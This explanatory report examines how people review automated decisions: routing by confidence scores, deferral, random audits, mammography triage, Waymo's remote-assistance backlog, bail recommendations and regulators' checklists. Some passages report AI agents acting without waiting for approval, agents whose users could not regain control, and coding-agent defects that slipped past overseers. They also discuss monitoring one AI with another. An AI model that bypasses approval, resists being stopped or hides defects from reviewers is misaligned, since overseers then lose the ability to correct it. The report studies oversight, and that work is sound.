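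*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only needs to determine which side of the threshold a claim falls on, not its exact probability. With *c* at 0.2, the system approves a claimant whose chance of qualifying is above 80 per cent, whether that chance is 88 or 96 per cent.

Last year, 2,000 of the office's claims each month had a confidence score of 97 per cent or less, so under Chow's rule the officer would review them all. The officer has time for only 500. The 500 with the lowest scores (80 per cent or less) contain 115 of the 200 errors, compared with 10 in a random 500. Reviewing the other 1,500 would take 450 hours and find 45 more errors, at ten hours each. Each error causes 800 minutes (about 13 hours) of trouble, which is more than the time needed to find it, so the office could justify hiring three more officers.

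A queue of uncertain claims also makes an imperfect officer more useful. Because 23 per cent of the system's outputs in this queue are wrong, an officer who catches 70 per cent of errors and overturns 10 per cent of correct outputs would correct about 80 errors and create about 38 for every 500 claims reviewed. This assumes that the officer judges uncertain claims as well as ordinary ones, which may be optimistic if the claims that are hard for the system are also hard for people.

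Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule is not appropriate when a system only estimates them from data, as nearly all real systems do. Even small choices in how developers obtain the score can greatly change how many cases a person sees. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. The versions agreed with human coders on 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of questions. Yorke calculated that if an organisation had a person review every answer with a score below 0.99, that person would see between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of answers, depending on the version.

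With the default version, the rule would have referred 36.0 per cent of answers. The remaining answers agreed with the human coders 83.6 per cent of the time, against 69.6 per cent for all answers, so the score did pick out many doubtful ones. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, nearly every score was close to 1. The rule would have referred only 0.9 per cent of answers, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7 per cent, against 68.5 per cent overall. The method sometimes took the score from a point in the text before the final answer, which may explain why the score was a poor guide to whether that answer was right. With the same model and written policy, an office processing 10,000 documents could therefore have 3,600 to review or only 90, depending on whether the model wrote out its reasoning first.

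Another common idea is to run several versions and send a person only the cases on which the versions disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have referred 291 of 1,199 questions. But on another 191, all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. None of these would have reached a reviewer, though they make up more than half of the default version's disagreements with the coders. The coders may have made mistakes on some of them, since a question can fit more than one topic.

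### Unfamiliar inputs and confident mistakes

A system may assign high confidence to its decision on a kind of case that its developers never saw. *Out-of-distribution detection* methods are meant to find such cases by comparing each new case with the data used to build the system. Some measure how far the case is from the most similar past cases. Others estimate how common its combination of features was in that data, so they could flag a 22-year-old with a pension.

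How unfamiliar a case looks is an imperfect guide to whether the output is wrong. If reviews went to the most unfamiliar cases, the retired trapeze artist would probably get one that a courier needed more, because a month of high pay looks normal. An office therefore has to find out whether choosing cases by unfamiliarity would catch more errors than the low-confidence queue it would replace.

In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) made this comparison for software that detects attacks on computer networks. They left one type of attack out of the training data, so the software often mistook it for harmless activity, sometimes with high confidence. Reviewers could check a tenth of the cases. The table gives the number of errors in the low-confidence queue and how many more or fewer each of the other methods found with the same number of reviews. *Energy* measures unfamiliarity using the software's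 own outputs, while *Trust Score* uses a case's distance from past examples. PairAudit is Tao and Jiang's method.

| Attack missing from the training data | Errors in the low-confidence queue | Energy | Trust Score | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 225 | −37 | −24 | +103 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1,098 | −270 | +887 | +790 |
| Ransom denial of service | 440 | −13 | −41 | +340 |
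| Cross-site scripting | 383 | +26 | +167 | +80 |

Energy did worse than low confidence in three of the four tests. Trust Score did worse than low confidence in two and beat PairAudit in the other two, so no method was best in all four.

PairAudit's most useful feature for other organisations is that it tests a new queue before adopting it:

1. Keep about two thirds of the low-confidence queue. For the remaining third, propose replacements from outside it. In the network tests these were cases whose predictions fitted oddly with those of the computers around them.
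2. Pair each proposed case with one that it would push out.
3. Have reviewers check both cases in a few randomly chosen pairs, and count which side contains more errors.
4. Make the rest of the exchange if the proposed side is very likely to win overall. Otherwise go back to the old queue.

Deciding whether to replace the old queue took between 5 and 7 per cent of the reviews. In a control test on a network of physics researchers, the proposed queue was much worse than the old one, and the method rejected it after 66 reviews. The method found 1,097 errors in total, compared with 1,120 for the old queue alone and 863 if the proposed queue had replaced it without testing.

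The benefits office could test an officer's hunch about the couriers in this way. About 150 of the couriers' 200 refusals were wrong, but none of them was in the low-confidence queue. The office could pair ten of these refusals with ten queued claims that had a score of 80 per cent. It would expect seven or eight errors among the couriers' claims and two among the queued ones. If it then replaced 200 of the queue's claims with the couriers' 200, the officer would see 225 of the month's 350 errors instead of 115.

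Tao and Jiang used the datasets' recorded labels in place of reviewers' answers, so the simulated reviewers never made a mistake. They also chose the four tests after the fact and counted every corrected error as equally valuable.

### Learning where the officer is better

Low confidence shows where the system is weak, but not whether the person is any stronger. *Learning to defer*, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to work by Madras and colleagues, models both. If *s* is the probability that the system gets a case wrong, *r* the probability that the reviewer does, and *c* again the cost of a review, the case should go to the reviewer when

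*s* > *r* + *c*.

Chow's rule is essentially the special case in which the reviewer never errs. The difference matters when some uncertain claims are hard for everybody:

| Type of claim | System wrong | Officer wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 20% | 5% | Officer |
| Child living with each parent in turn | 20% | 25% | System |
| Steady wage | 1% | 2% | System |

With 100 claims of each of the first two types, a low-confidence queue would send all 200 to the officer, who would get 30 wrong. If the officer decided only the claims with irregular pay, the total would fall to 25 errors and the officer would have half as many claims to decide. With several officers, the office could estimate *r* for each and send a claim to whoever handles that type best.

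*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested such matching on small photographs that people had labelled in an earlier study. The researchers divided the labels into three groups and treated each group as one expert, who answered by drawing a label at random. Their algorithm sent pictures to more accurate experts than the comparison method did, and made fewer mistakes overall. No one reviewed the referred pictures during the test, so it could not show how people respond to a stream of difficult cases.

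To estimate *r*, an office would have to collect many decisions by officers on each type of claim and establish which were right. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce the number of expert answers needed for training. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. If the office stops sending custody claims to officers because they used to get a quarter of them wrong, it will not find out that a training course has since improved their decisions. The office could avoid this by occasionally sending an officer a claim that the rule would keep from them.

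### Why some reviews should be random

The change in the couriers' pay added errors only among high-confidence claims, so the queue of 500 contained 115 errors before and after the change. An office that judged its system by the errors in this queue would conclude that nothing had happened. It also wouldn't know how many errors it was missing in an ordinary month, because nobody reads the other 9,500 claims.

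The office can estimate this number by spending some reviews on a random sample of the claims outside the queue:

| Use of 500 reviews | Errors seen before the change (of 200) | Errors seen after it (of 350) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 10 | 18 |
| 500 with the lowest confidence | 115 | 115 |
| 400 with the lowest confidence, 100 at random from the rest | 96 | 98 |
| 100 with the lowest confidence, 400 at random from the rest | 42 | 48 |

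If the office sets aside 100 reviews a month for a random sample, it misses about 19 errors that it would otherwise have seen. Each error in the sample represents 96 among the 9,600 claims outside the queue. A single month's sample gives only a very rough estimate. If it contains one error, the true number outside the queue could be anything from a handful to about 500. After a year of steady conditions, the office would expect 13 errors in 1,200 sampled claims, and could estimate the monthly number at between about 55 and 180.

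That is good enough to judge the queue but far too slow to catch a shift. The cumulative sum test needs a weekly sample of 100, which would take most of the budget (last row of the table). An office with one reviewer can't both find most of the known kinds of error and quickly notice new ones.

The office can sample some kinds of claim more heavily than others, as long as it records each claim's chance of selection. It could sample one refusal in 50 and one approval in 200, which comes to about 110 reviews a month. Each wrong refusal in the sample would then represent 50, and each wrong approval 200. It would also be sensible to mix the sampled claims into the queue unmarked, because an officer who knows that a claim was chosen at random has reason to expect no error and may check it less carefully.

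In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor American households buy food, every state draws a random sample of households each month. Auditors re-examine the households' files, interview them again and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, meaning the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a strong reason to correct errors before they pay out benefits.

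Chohlas-Wood used the audit data to simulate three ways of choosing what staff should check. With *risk ranking*, a statistical model orders claims by their probability of error, and staff search the riskiest for mistakes. With *AI flags*, a language model compares the documents with the recorded entries and marks specific discrepancies. In the combined method, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest claims, and then search claims without flags.

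Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6 per cent, the combined method brought 26 below the threshold, risk ranking 25 and AI flags 19. Where the combined method and risk ranking both succeeded, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much staff time.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 per cent of the time, while searching one part of a claim takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. So even when an error is present, correcting it takes about 6 minutes with a flag and 20 without one. The simulation assumed that the language model would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 per cent of its flags would be right. No language model read files, and no staff checked flags. The conclusion that the combined method costs less held under many changes to these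 figures, but a state would need a pilot to learn whether its own figures fall within the range where it holds.

AI flags worked less well on their own because they could not reveal a job that the claimant had never mentioned. In Massachusetts, such errors kept the simulated rate above 6 per cent however many flags staff checked. The random audits find these errors because auditors interview people again instead of relying only on the file.

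### One radiologist or two

The studies by Yorke, by Tao and Jiang, and by Chohlas-Wood did not use working reviewers. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists read real images and decided which women to call back. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

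In the AI-supported group, an AI system gave each examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The system also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
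| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial established that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse. ecancer reports that, in an earlier analysis, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. That works out at just over one reading per woman instead of two.

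The trial tested the routing and the decision support together, so its results do not show how much each contributed. The support may account for most of the extra cancers detected, and the routing for most of the time saved. The results also do not show what would happen if some images were left unread, because at least one radiologist read every woman's images.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used past examinations to estimate what would happen if radiologists did not read those with lower AI risk scores. They would have had 54 per cent fewer examinations to read, and there would have been 39 per cent fewer false positives. But they would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the reduction in reading would differ in a real programme. Because some patients with low scores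 had cancer, having one radiologist read each low-scoring examination is a reasonable safeguard.

Routing is easier to judge in cancer screening than in the benefits office, where a wrongly refused claimant may never come to anyone's attention. Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and registries record them, so researchers can count misses among women with low scores without a random sample.

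### When many cases arrive at once

A trigger or confidence threshold determines which cases go to a person, but not how many. In ordinary conditions the number varies little from day to day, so an organisation can plan its staffing around it. But when conditions change, thousands of cases can meet the same criterion at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo operates driverless taxis there. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request for advice to a remote team. The person who answers can indicate the safest action but does not drive the car.

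Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not continue without outside help. The company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once. Some reports wrongly gave 1,593 as the number of cars. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the others. Waymo declined to tell the city how long the cars stood in the road. The San Francisco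 County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This ratio can work well if cars need help at different times. Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour. On average, 50 of the 3,000 cars need an operator at any moment, and 70 operators can cope. If 800 of the cars reach traffic lights that have lost power and each needs six minutes an hour instead, the average rises to about 117. Even with all 70 operators on duty, the queue would grow until requests for help fell.

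The backlog also delayed people trying to report it. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. From July 2026, a California law required companies like Waymo to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It now gives the cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This removes some human checks, so safety at those intersections depends more on the cars' own decisions. The change also helps only with power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service again in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets.

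Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for major failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved staffing for large incidents and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but gave no numbers. More staff may not be enough if they answer each request separately. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so operators might have needed to move particular cars first.

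A benefits office would face a slower version of the same problem. Suppose a large payroll company changes the layout of its payslips, and the system's confidence falls below the threshold on 1,500 more claims a month. The officer now receives 100 referrals a day and can review 25. After 20 working days, 1,500 claims are waiting, and a new one will wait about 60 working days. If the officer reads all 100 each day instead, the time per claim falls from 18 minutes to four and a half.

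The office should decide in advance what happens to a claim while it waits, because a delay can harm a tenant whose rent is due. The office could pay a provisional amount after two weeks and adjust it later, though it would not recover every overpayment. It could also look for a common cause before reviewing the files one by one, because a single correction to how the system reads the new payslips might settle most of the 1,500 claims.

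## From noticing an error to correcting it

Even if the right claims reach an officer and the officer sees that an output is wrong, the claimant may still get the wrong letter. The officer also has to be able to act on the doubt, and then do so.

### Disagreeing without changing anything

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded noticing an error and correcting it as separate steps. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI system's score and reasons for each rating, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

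The analysis covers 26 planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of them and with 10 per cent of the AI's correct scores, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. But they revised their own ratings almost as often after a correct score (17 per cent) as after a planted error (21 per cent). So in at least 23 per cent of the ratings with a planted error, an expert disagreed with the AI but did not revise their own rating.

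In this study, that was usually sensible. The experts had already given their own rating, so they could reject the AI's score by leaving theirs unchanged. For a benefits officer, by contrast, the proposed refusal takes effect unless the officer overrides it, so if the officer doubts the decision to refuse the widow but does nothing, she is still refused.

### Why people leave an error in place

Some reviewers cannot change the output. In the benefits office, for example, an officer might be able to add a note to the widow's file but not stop the letter. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organisations can keep human review in name while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to use it. Their article is a perspective and does not measure how common this is.

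A person overseeing an AI agent can have the power to intervene and still be too late to prevent harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents by what went wrong after the agent made an error. In some, nobody noticed the error before it affected other people or later steps. In others, the user noticed but had no time to prevent the immediate consequence, for instance because the agent had completed an important action without waiting for approval. In a third group, the user tried to stop the agent or take over but could not regain control. A stop button helps with the second group only if the agent pauses long enough for someone to press it.

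Paperwork can also discourage officers from correcting errors. Suppose an officer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to fill in a 20-minute form to override it. An officer who overrides five of the day's 50 claims spends 100 minutes on forms, which cuts the time for reading each claim from nine minutes to seven. The form discourages careless overrides, and the written reasons are useful, but it also makes agreeing the quickest way to finish a difficult file. The office could reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of confirmations.

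Officers can also be blamed more for wrongly overriding the system than for wrongly agreeing with it. If an officer pays a claimant whom the system recommended refusing, and the claimant turns out to have lied, the officer's name is on the override, whereas a wrongful refusal that the officer confirms looks like the system's mistake. Fear of blame led some of the pretrial officers in Virginia to recommend detention.

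Finally, an officer may be able to correct one claim but have nowhere to report that hundreds of others have the same fault. If officers read one in ten of the couriers' claims and override every wrong refusal they see, they correct 15 of the 150 each month. The other 135 stand unless somebody with authority over the income estimate hears about them. At Michigan's hospital, the nurses' complaints about sepsis alerts led to action because a committee could pause the alert.

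### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Fear of blame is hard to observe directly, but a change in Kentucky's bail rules offers indirect evidence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout, court staff used the same points checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. They then telephoned a judge, who decided on bail within minutes.

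In June 2011, a new law began to recommend that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The risk calculation stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason by telephone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Before the change, 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges set bail without money in only 32 per cent. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation after the change, with high-risk cases, which had none before or after. Decisions to set bail without money rose by about 50 per cent in the low- and moderate-risk cases.

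The recommendation may not account for all of this, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjustment for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need of a score to see that these defendants were low risk, so the score can't explain much of that increase.

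Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the personal penalty a judge faces for some mistakes. In the model, a judge incurs a penalty if a defendant who is required to pay money stays in jail, or if one released without paying commits misconduct. The judge chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. Suppose that requiring money leads to detention half the time, with a penalty of 1, so the expected penalty is 0.5. Release without money leads to misconduct 15 per cent of the time. If the resulting criticism carries a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 0.75 and the judge requires money. If the judge can answer critics by pointing to the law's recommendation, the penalty for misconduct might fall to 3. The expected penalty for release is then 0.45, so the judge releases the same defendant on the same evidence.

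The study gives good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk, but it is less conclusive about why. Judges may have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the legislature wanted, or followed it because that was easier than giving a reason. Albright relies partly on anecdotes for the role of blame, such as a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment.

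Albright also cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences. Similarly, in the benefits office, a screen that displays "refuse" may lead to more refusals than one that displays a score of 65 and the reasons for it. Removing the word might make officers more willing to act on their doubts, but it would also reduce the influence of the correct recommendations, which are far more numerous.

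### Override, ask, escalate or suspend

An officer with enough authority has several possible responses, and the right one depends on what has gone wrong:

| Response | Isolated error: the cleaner's misread payslip | Unusual case: the widow's insurance money | Shift: the couriers' new pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Correct the income and approve the claim | Approve once the exemption is confirmed | Approve this courier, which leaves the other refusals in place |
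| Request more information | Only if the payslip is illegible | Ask for the insurer's letter | Ask for several months' payslips, and ask the firm how it now pays |
| Escalate | If the scanner keeps making the same mistake | If the exemption's wording is unclear | Always, because somebody has to change the income estimate |
| Suspend | No | No | Stop automatic refusals of people paid by the parcel |

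At first the officer may not know which column applies. Asking for information is often the best start, because the officer can do it for a single claim and it does little harm if the output was right. But a tenant who has to wait three weeks for a letter from an employer may fall behind with the rent unless the office makes a provisional payment.

An office can suspend one type of automated decision without stopping the whole system. The couriers make up about 200 refusals a month, and at 18 minutes each an officer could decide them by hand in 60 hours. If the office stopped the whole system, and deciding a claim from scratch took 45 minutes, the month's 10,000 claims would need 7,500 hours. Ten officers have 1,500 hours a month between them, so each month's claims would take them five months. A sensible officer would hesitate to cause that delay, and would be more likely to use an option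 that suspends only one type of decision.

After suspending the refusals, the office still has to find the people it has already refused. If the delivery firm changed its pay three months ago, the office has refused about 600 people since then, about 450 of them wrongly. The officer who noticed the pattern will rarely have the time or access to reopen those files, so the escalation should go to someone who has both.

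### Why the override rate is not enough

Organisations often count overrides because the software records them automatically. The count reveals little without knowing which outputs were wrong. Suppose four officers each review 1,000 claims, of which the system has got 20 wrong:

| Officer | Overrides | Correct overrides | System's errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
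| A | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Officers A and B both override as many claims as the system got wrong, but A removes more than half of the errors and B nearly doubles them. Officer C very rarely overrides the system and still improves the results. A manager who set a target of 20 overrides would pressure C to become more like B.

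In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. In Ghanem's view, a person who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing its decisions. That inference is fair over a year but can be wrong over shorter periods, partly because there is about a 36 per cent chance that a day's 50 claims contain no errors. An officer with a *d′* of 1.8 who used the best threshold would override only about three claims in 1,000, so two weeks without an override would not be unusual.

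Overseers can also appear diligent and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that produced no error message. They ran tests and inspected the results, so a log of their activity would have looked like diligent review. But they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

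### Three better measures

*The accuracy of overrides* is the share of overrides that turn out to be right. To measure it, a colleague who does not know what the officer or the system decided can re-examine each overridden claim from the original documents. Officer C would score 100 per cent and B 10 per cent. On its own, this measure rewards caution, because C would get a perfect score despite letting 16 errors through. The office therefore also needs to know the hit rate.

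An office can use *planted errors* to estimate how often its officers catch mistakes in automated decisions. It puts claims with known mistakes into the queue, counts how many of the mistakes the officers identify, and ensures that none of the false decisions reaches a claimant. About 80 planted errors are enough for a useful estimate, and the office does not have to search thousands of real claims for mistakes. It also has to check how officers treat correct outputs in the same queue, because otherwise an officer could pass by doubting everything.

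The result applies only to the kind of error planted. If the office swaps digits in recorded incomes, the test measures whether officers would catch the cleaner's payslip, but not how they would handle the widow's case. Ghanem offers a way to check whether results on planted errors hold for real ones, designed mainly for one AI model reviewing the work of another. It divides the share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors the reviewer misses. If officers miss 30 per cent of the planted errors but 60 per cent of the real ones found by later re-examination, the ratio is 2. The test has then made the officers look much better at catching the system's errors than they are, perhaps because its real mistakes look plausible to them.

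In a *blind second review*, another officer decides the claim without seeing the output or the first officer's decision. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant, such as the widow's. The two officers may still miss the same error. In one of the EduPanel videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts independently rated the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI pointed out the mistake. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than a check against a reliable source.

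### Two regulators' indicators

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers similar ground in *Human review*, which sets out expectations and further options for organisations that use AI. Both go well beyond counting overrides:

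| Subject | EDPS checklist | ICO guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | Measure the error detection rate; plant anomalies regularly where this harms nobody | Consider "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information |
| Overrides | Measure their frequency; record and analyse all of them | Log each one with the reasons |
| Reviewers' own mistakes | Record how often reviewers agree; test their decisions without the system | Be able to re-review and overturn their decisions; consider tools that find errors they introduce |
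| Sampling | Audit a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, with different outcomes | Document the sample's method and size, target accuracy and acceptable error |
| Workload | Set a maximum per shift, with no other tasks during oversight | Assign a manageable caseload |
| Serious faults | Let reviewers halt the system without risk of reprisal | Consider a fallback, such as partly or fully manual processing |

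The EDPS is stronger on the obstacles to acting. It asks organisations to protect reviewers from reprisal, to investigate the root causes of a failure instead of looking for scapegoats, and to have a formal way to settle disagreements between a reviewer and a system that reports high confidence. The ICO pays more attention to the damage reviewers do. Its guidance warns that their decisions could introduce errors into a system's future behaviour, which could happen if developers retrain it on bad overrides.

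Neither document states what hit rate or false alarm rate is good enough. The omission is understandable because the break-even point depends on the system's accuracy, but an organisation could follow both documents fully and still have reviewers who make its decisions worse. The checks also take a lot of time. If auditing one decision took half an hour, a 10 per cent sample would occupy 500 of the benefits office's 1,500 hours a month.

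For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS also recommends that more than one person review the case independently. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and each of two officers catches 70 per cent of errors and doubts 10 per cent of correct outputs, with their mistakes unrelated. If the office overrides an output only when both officers doubt it, 102 errors remain and 98 new ones are created, for a total of 200, the same as the system alone. With one officer, the total would be 1,040. If either officer's doubt were enough to override the output, it would be 1,880. The rule for settling disagreements therefore matters more than the number of reviewers.

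The UK rules are not yet settled. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The accompanying draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reports that the ICO expected to publish final guidance in the summer, with a statutory code taking effect in 2027 at the earliest. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

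### Green's case against oversight policies

Better measurement might show that human review doesn't work. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments should find out whether it works before they use a system. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input.

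Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty system seem safe enough to adopt.

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any. Green also thinks the court should have resolved its doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness instead of passing them on to judges.

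Oversight policies can also shift blame from the people who choose a system to those who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief called their work sloppy. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to buy the system. Reviewers may therefore face blame for following a system's output as well as for departing from it.

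Green proposes replacing the general requirement for a human reviewer with a procedure in two stages:

1. The agency justifies the system in writing. It has to show that the use is not one that should be banned outright, that the system is accurate and fair enough for the task, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the system, experiments must first show that they can, beginning with members of the public and continuing with the staff who would do the work. The agency also has to plan how it will monitor them afterwards.
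2. The public or an elected body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the system without approval. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

The burden of proof would lie with the agency. Without evidence that oversight works, the assumption would be that it does not.

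### How much proof to demand

An office with many similar cases can realistically meet this demand. Suppose the officers' true hit rate is 70 per cent and their false alarm rate is 1 per cent, just below the break-even rate of 1.4 per cent. The office would need about 2,500 correct outputs to estimate the false alarm rate to within 0.4 points, and another 80 wrong ones to estimate the hit rate. If establishing the right answer takes half an hour per case and an officer's review takes nine minutes, the test would take about 1,700 hours. That is a little more than a month's work for ten officers, which seems reasonable for a system that will decide 120,000 claims a year.

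Waiting for proof also does harm if the existing process is worse. If officers working alone get 400 claims a month wrong and the reviewed system would get 236 wrong, a year's delay means almost 2,000 additional wrong decisions. Green answers that agencies can reform their work in other ways in the meantime. If the reviewed system is worse, delay prevents wrong decisions, and the office can't know which process is better without some kind of test. A limited trial, with the old process continuing for most claimants, would meet much of Green's concern.

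Sterz and colleagues see the research on oversight as mixed, while Green sees it as mostly negative. They mention experiments in which accuracy on certain tasks improved when a system narrowed the choice to a few answers and a person picked one. The Swedish mammography trial is another success. These results count against a general claim that people and systems work badly together, but they support Green's procedure, because in each case researchers tested a particular arrangement instead of assuming it would work.

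Green is less convincing in treating overrides as a sign that the system needs fixing. Green says that if a system leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the system. The office can add a field for the couriers' pay, but not for every event as rare as the widow's fire, and an officer deciding without a system would still need outside information about such events. The EDPS takes the more limited position that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its designers have dealt with the risks.

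Part of the disagreement is about what counts as oversight. Green means a person's judgement of a particular output when the system produces it. Gaube and colleagues also include people who follow results across many cases and can have the system redesigned. Like Green, they warn against giving reviewers responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. Their broader version is closer to the institutional control Green wants, but their framework is a proposal and does not show that this kind of oversight reduces errors.

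Proof in advance is hardest to obtain for AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing many-step behaviour takes far more resources than testing single answers. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is working. But the same difficulty makes it harder to know whether those people will notice a harmful action. A developer can at least plant faults in a sample of realistic tasks and count the faults that users catch and stop in time. The result would hold only for that version of the agent and those kinds of fault, so the developer would have to repeat the test after a major update. The EDPS likewise asks institutions to reassess their oversight procedures whenever the system changes.
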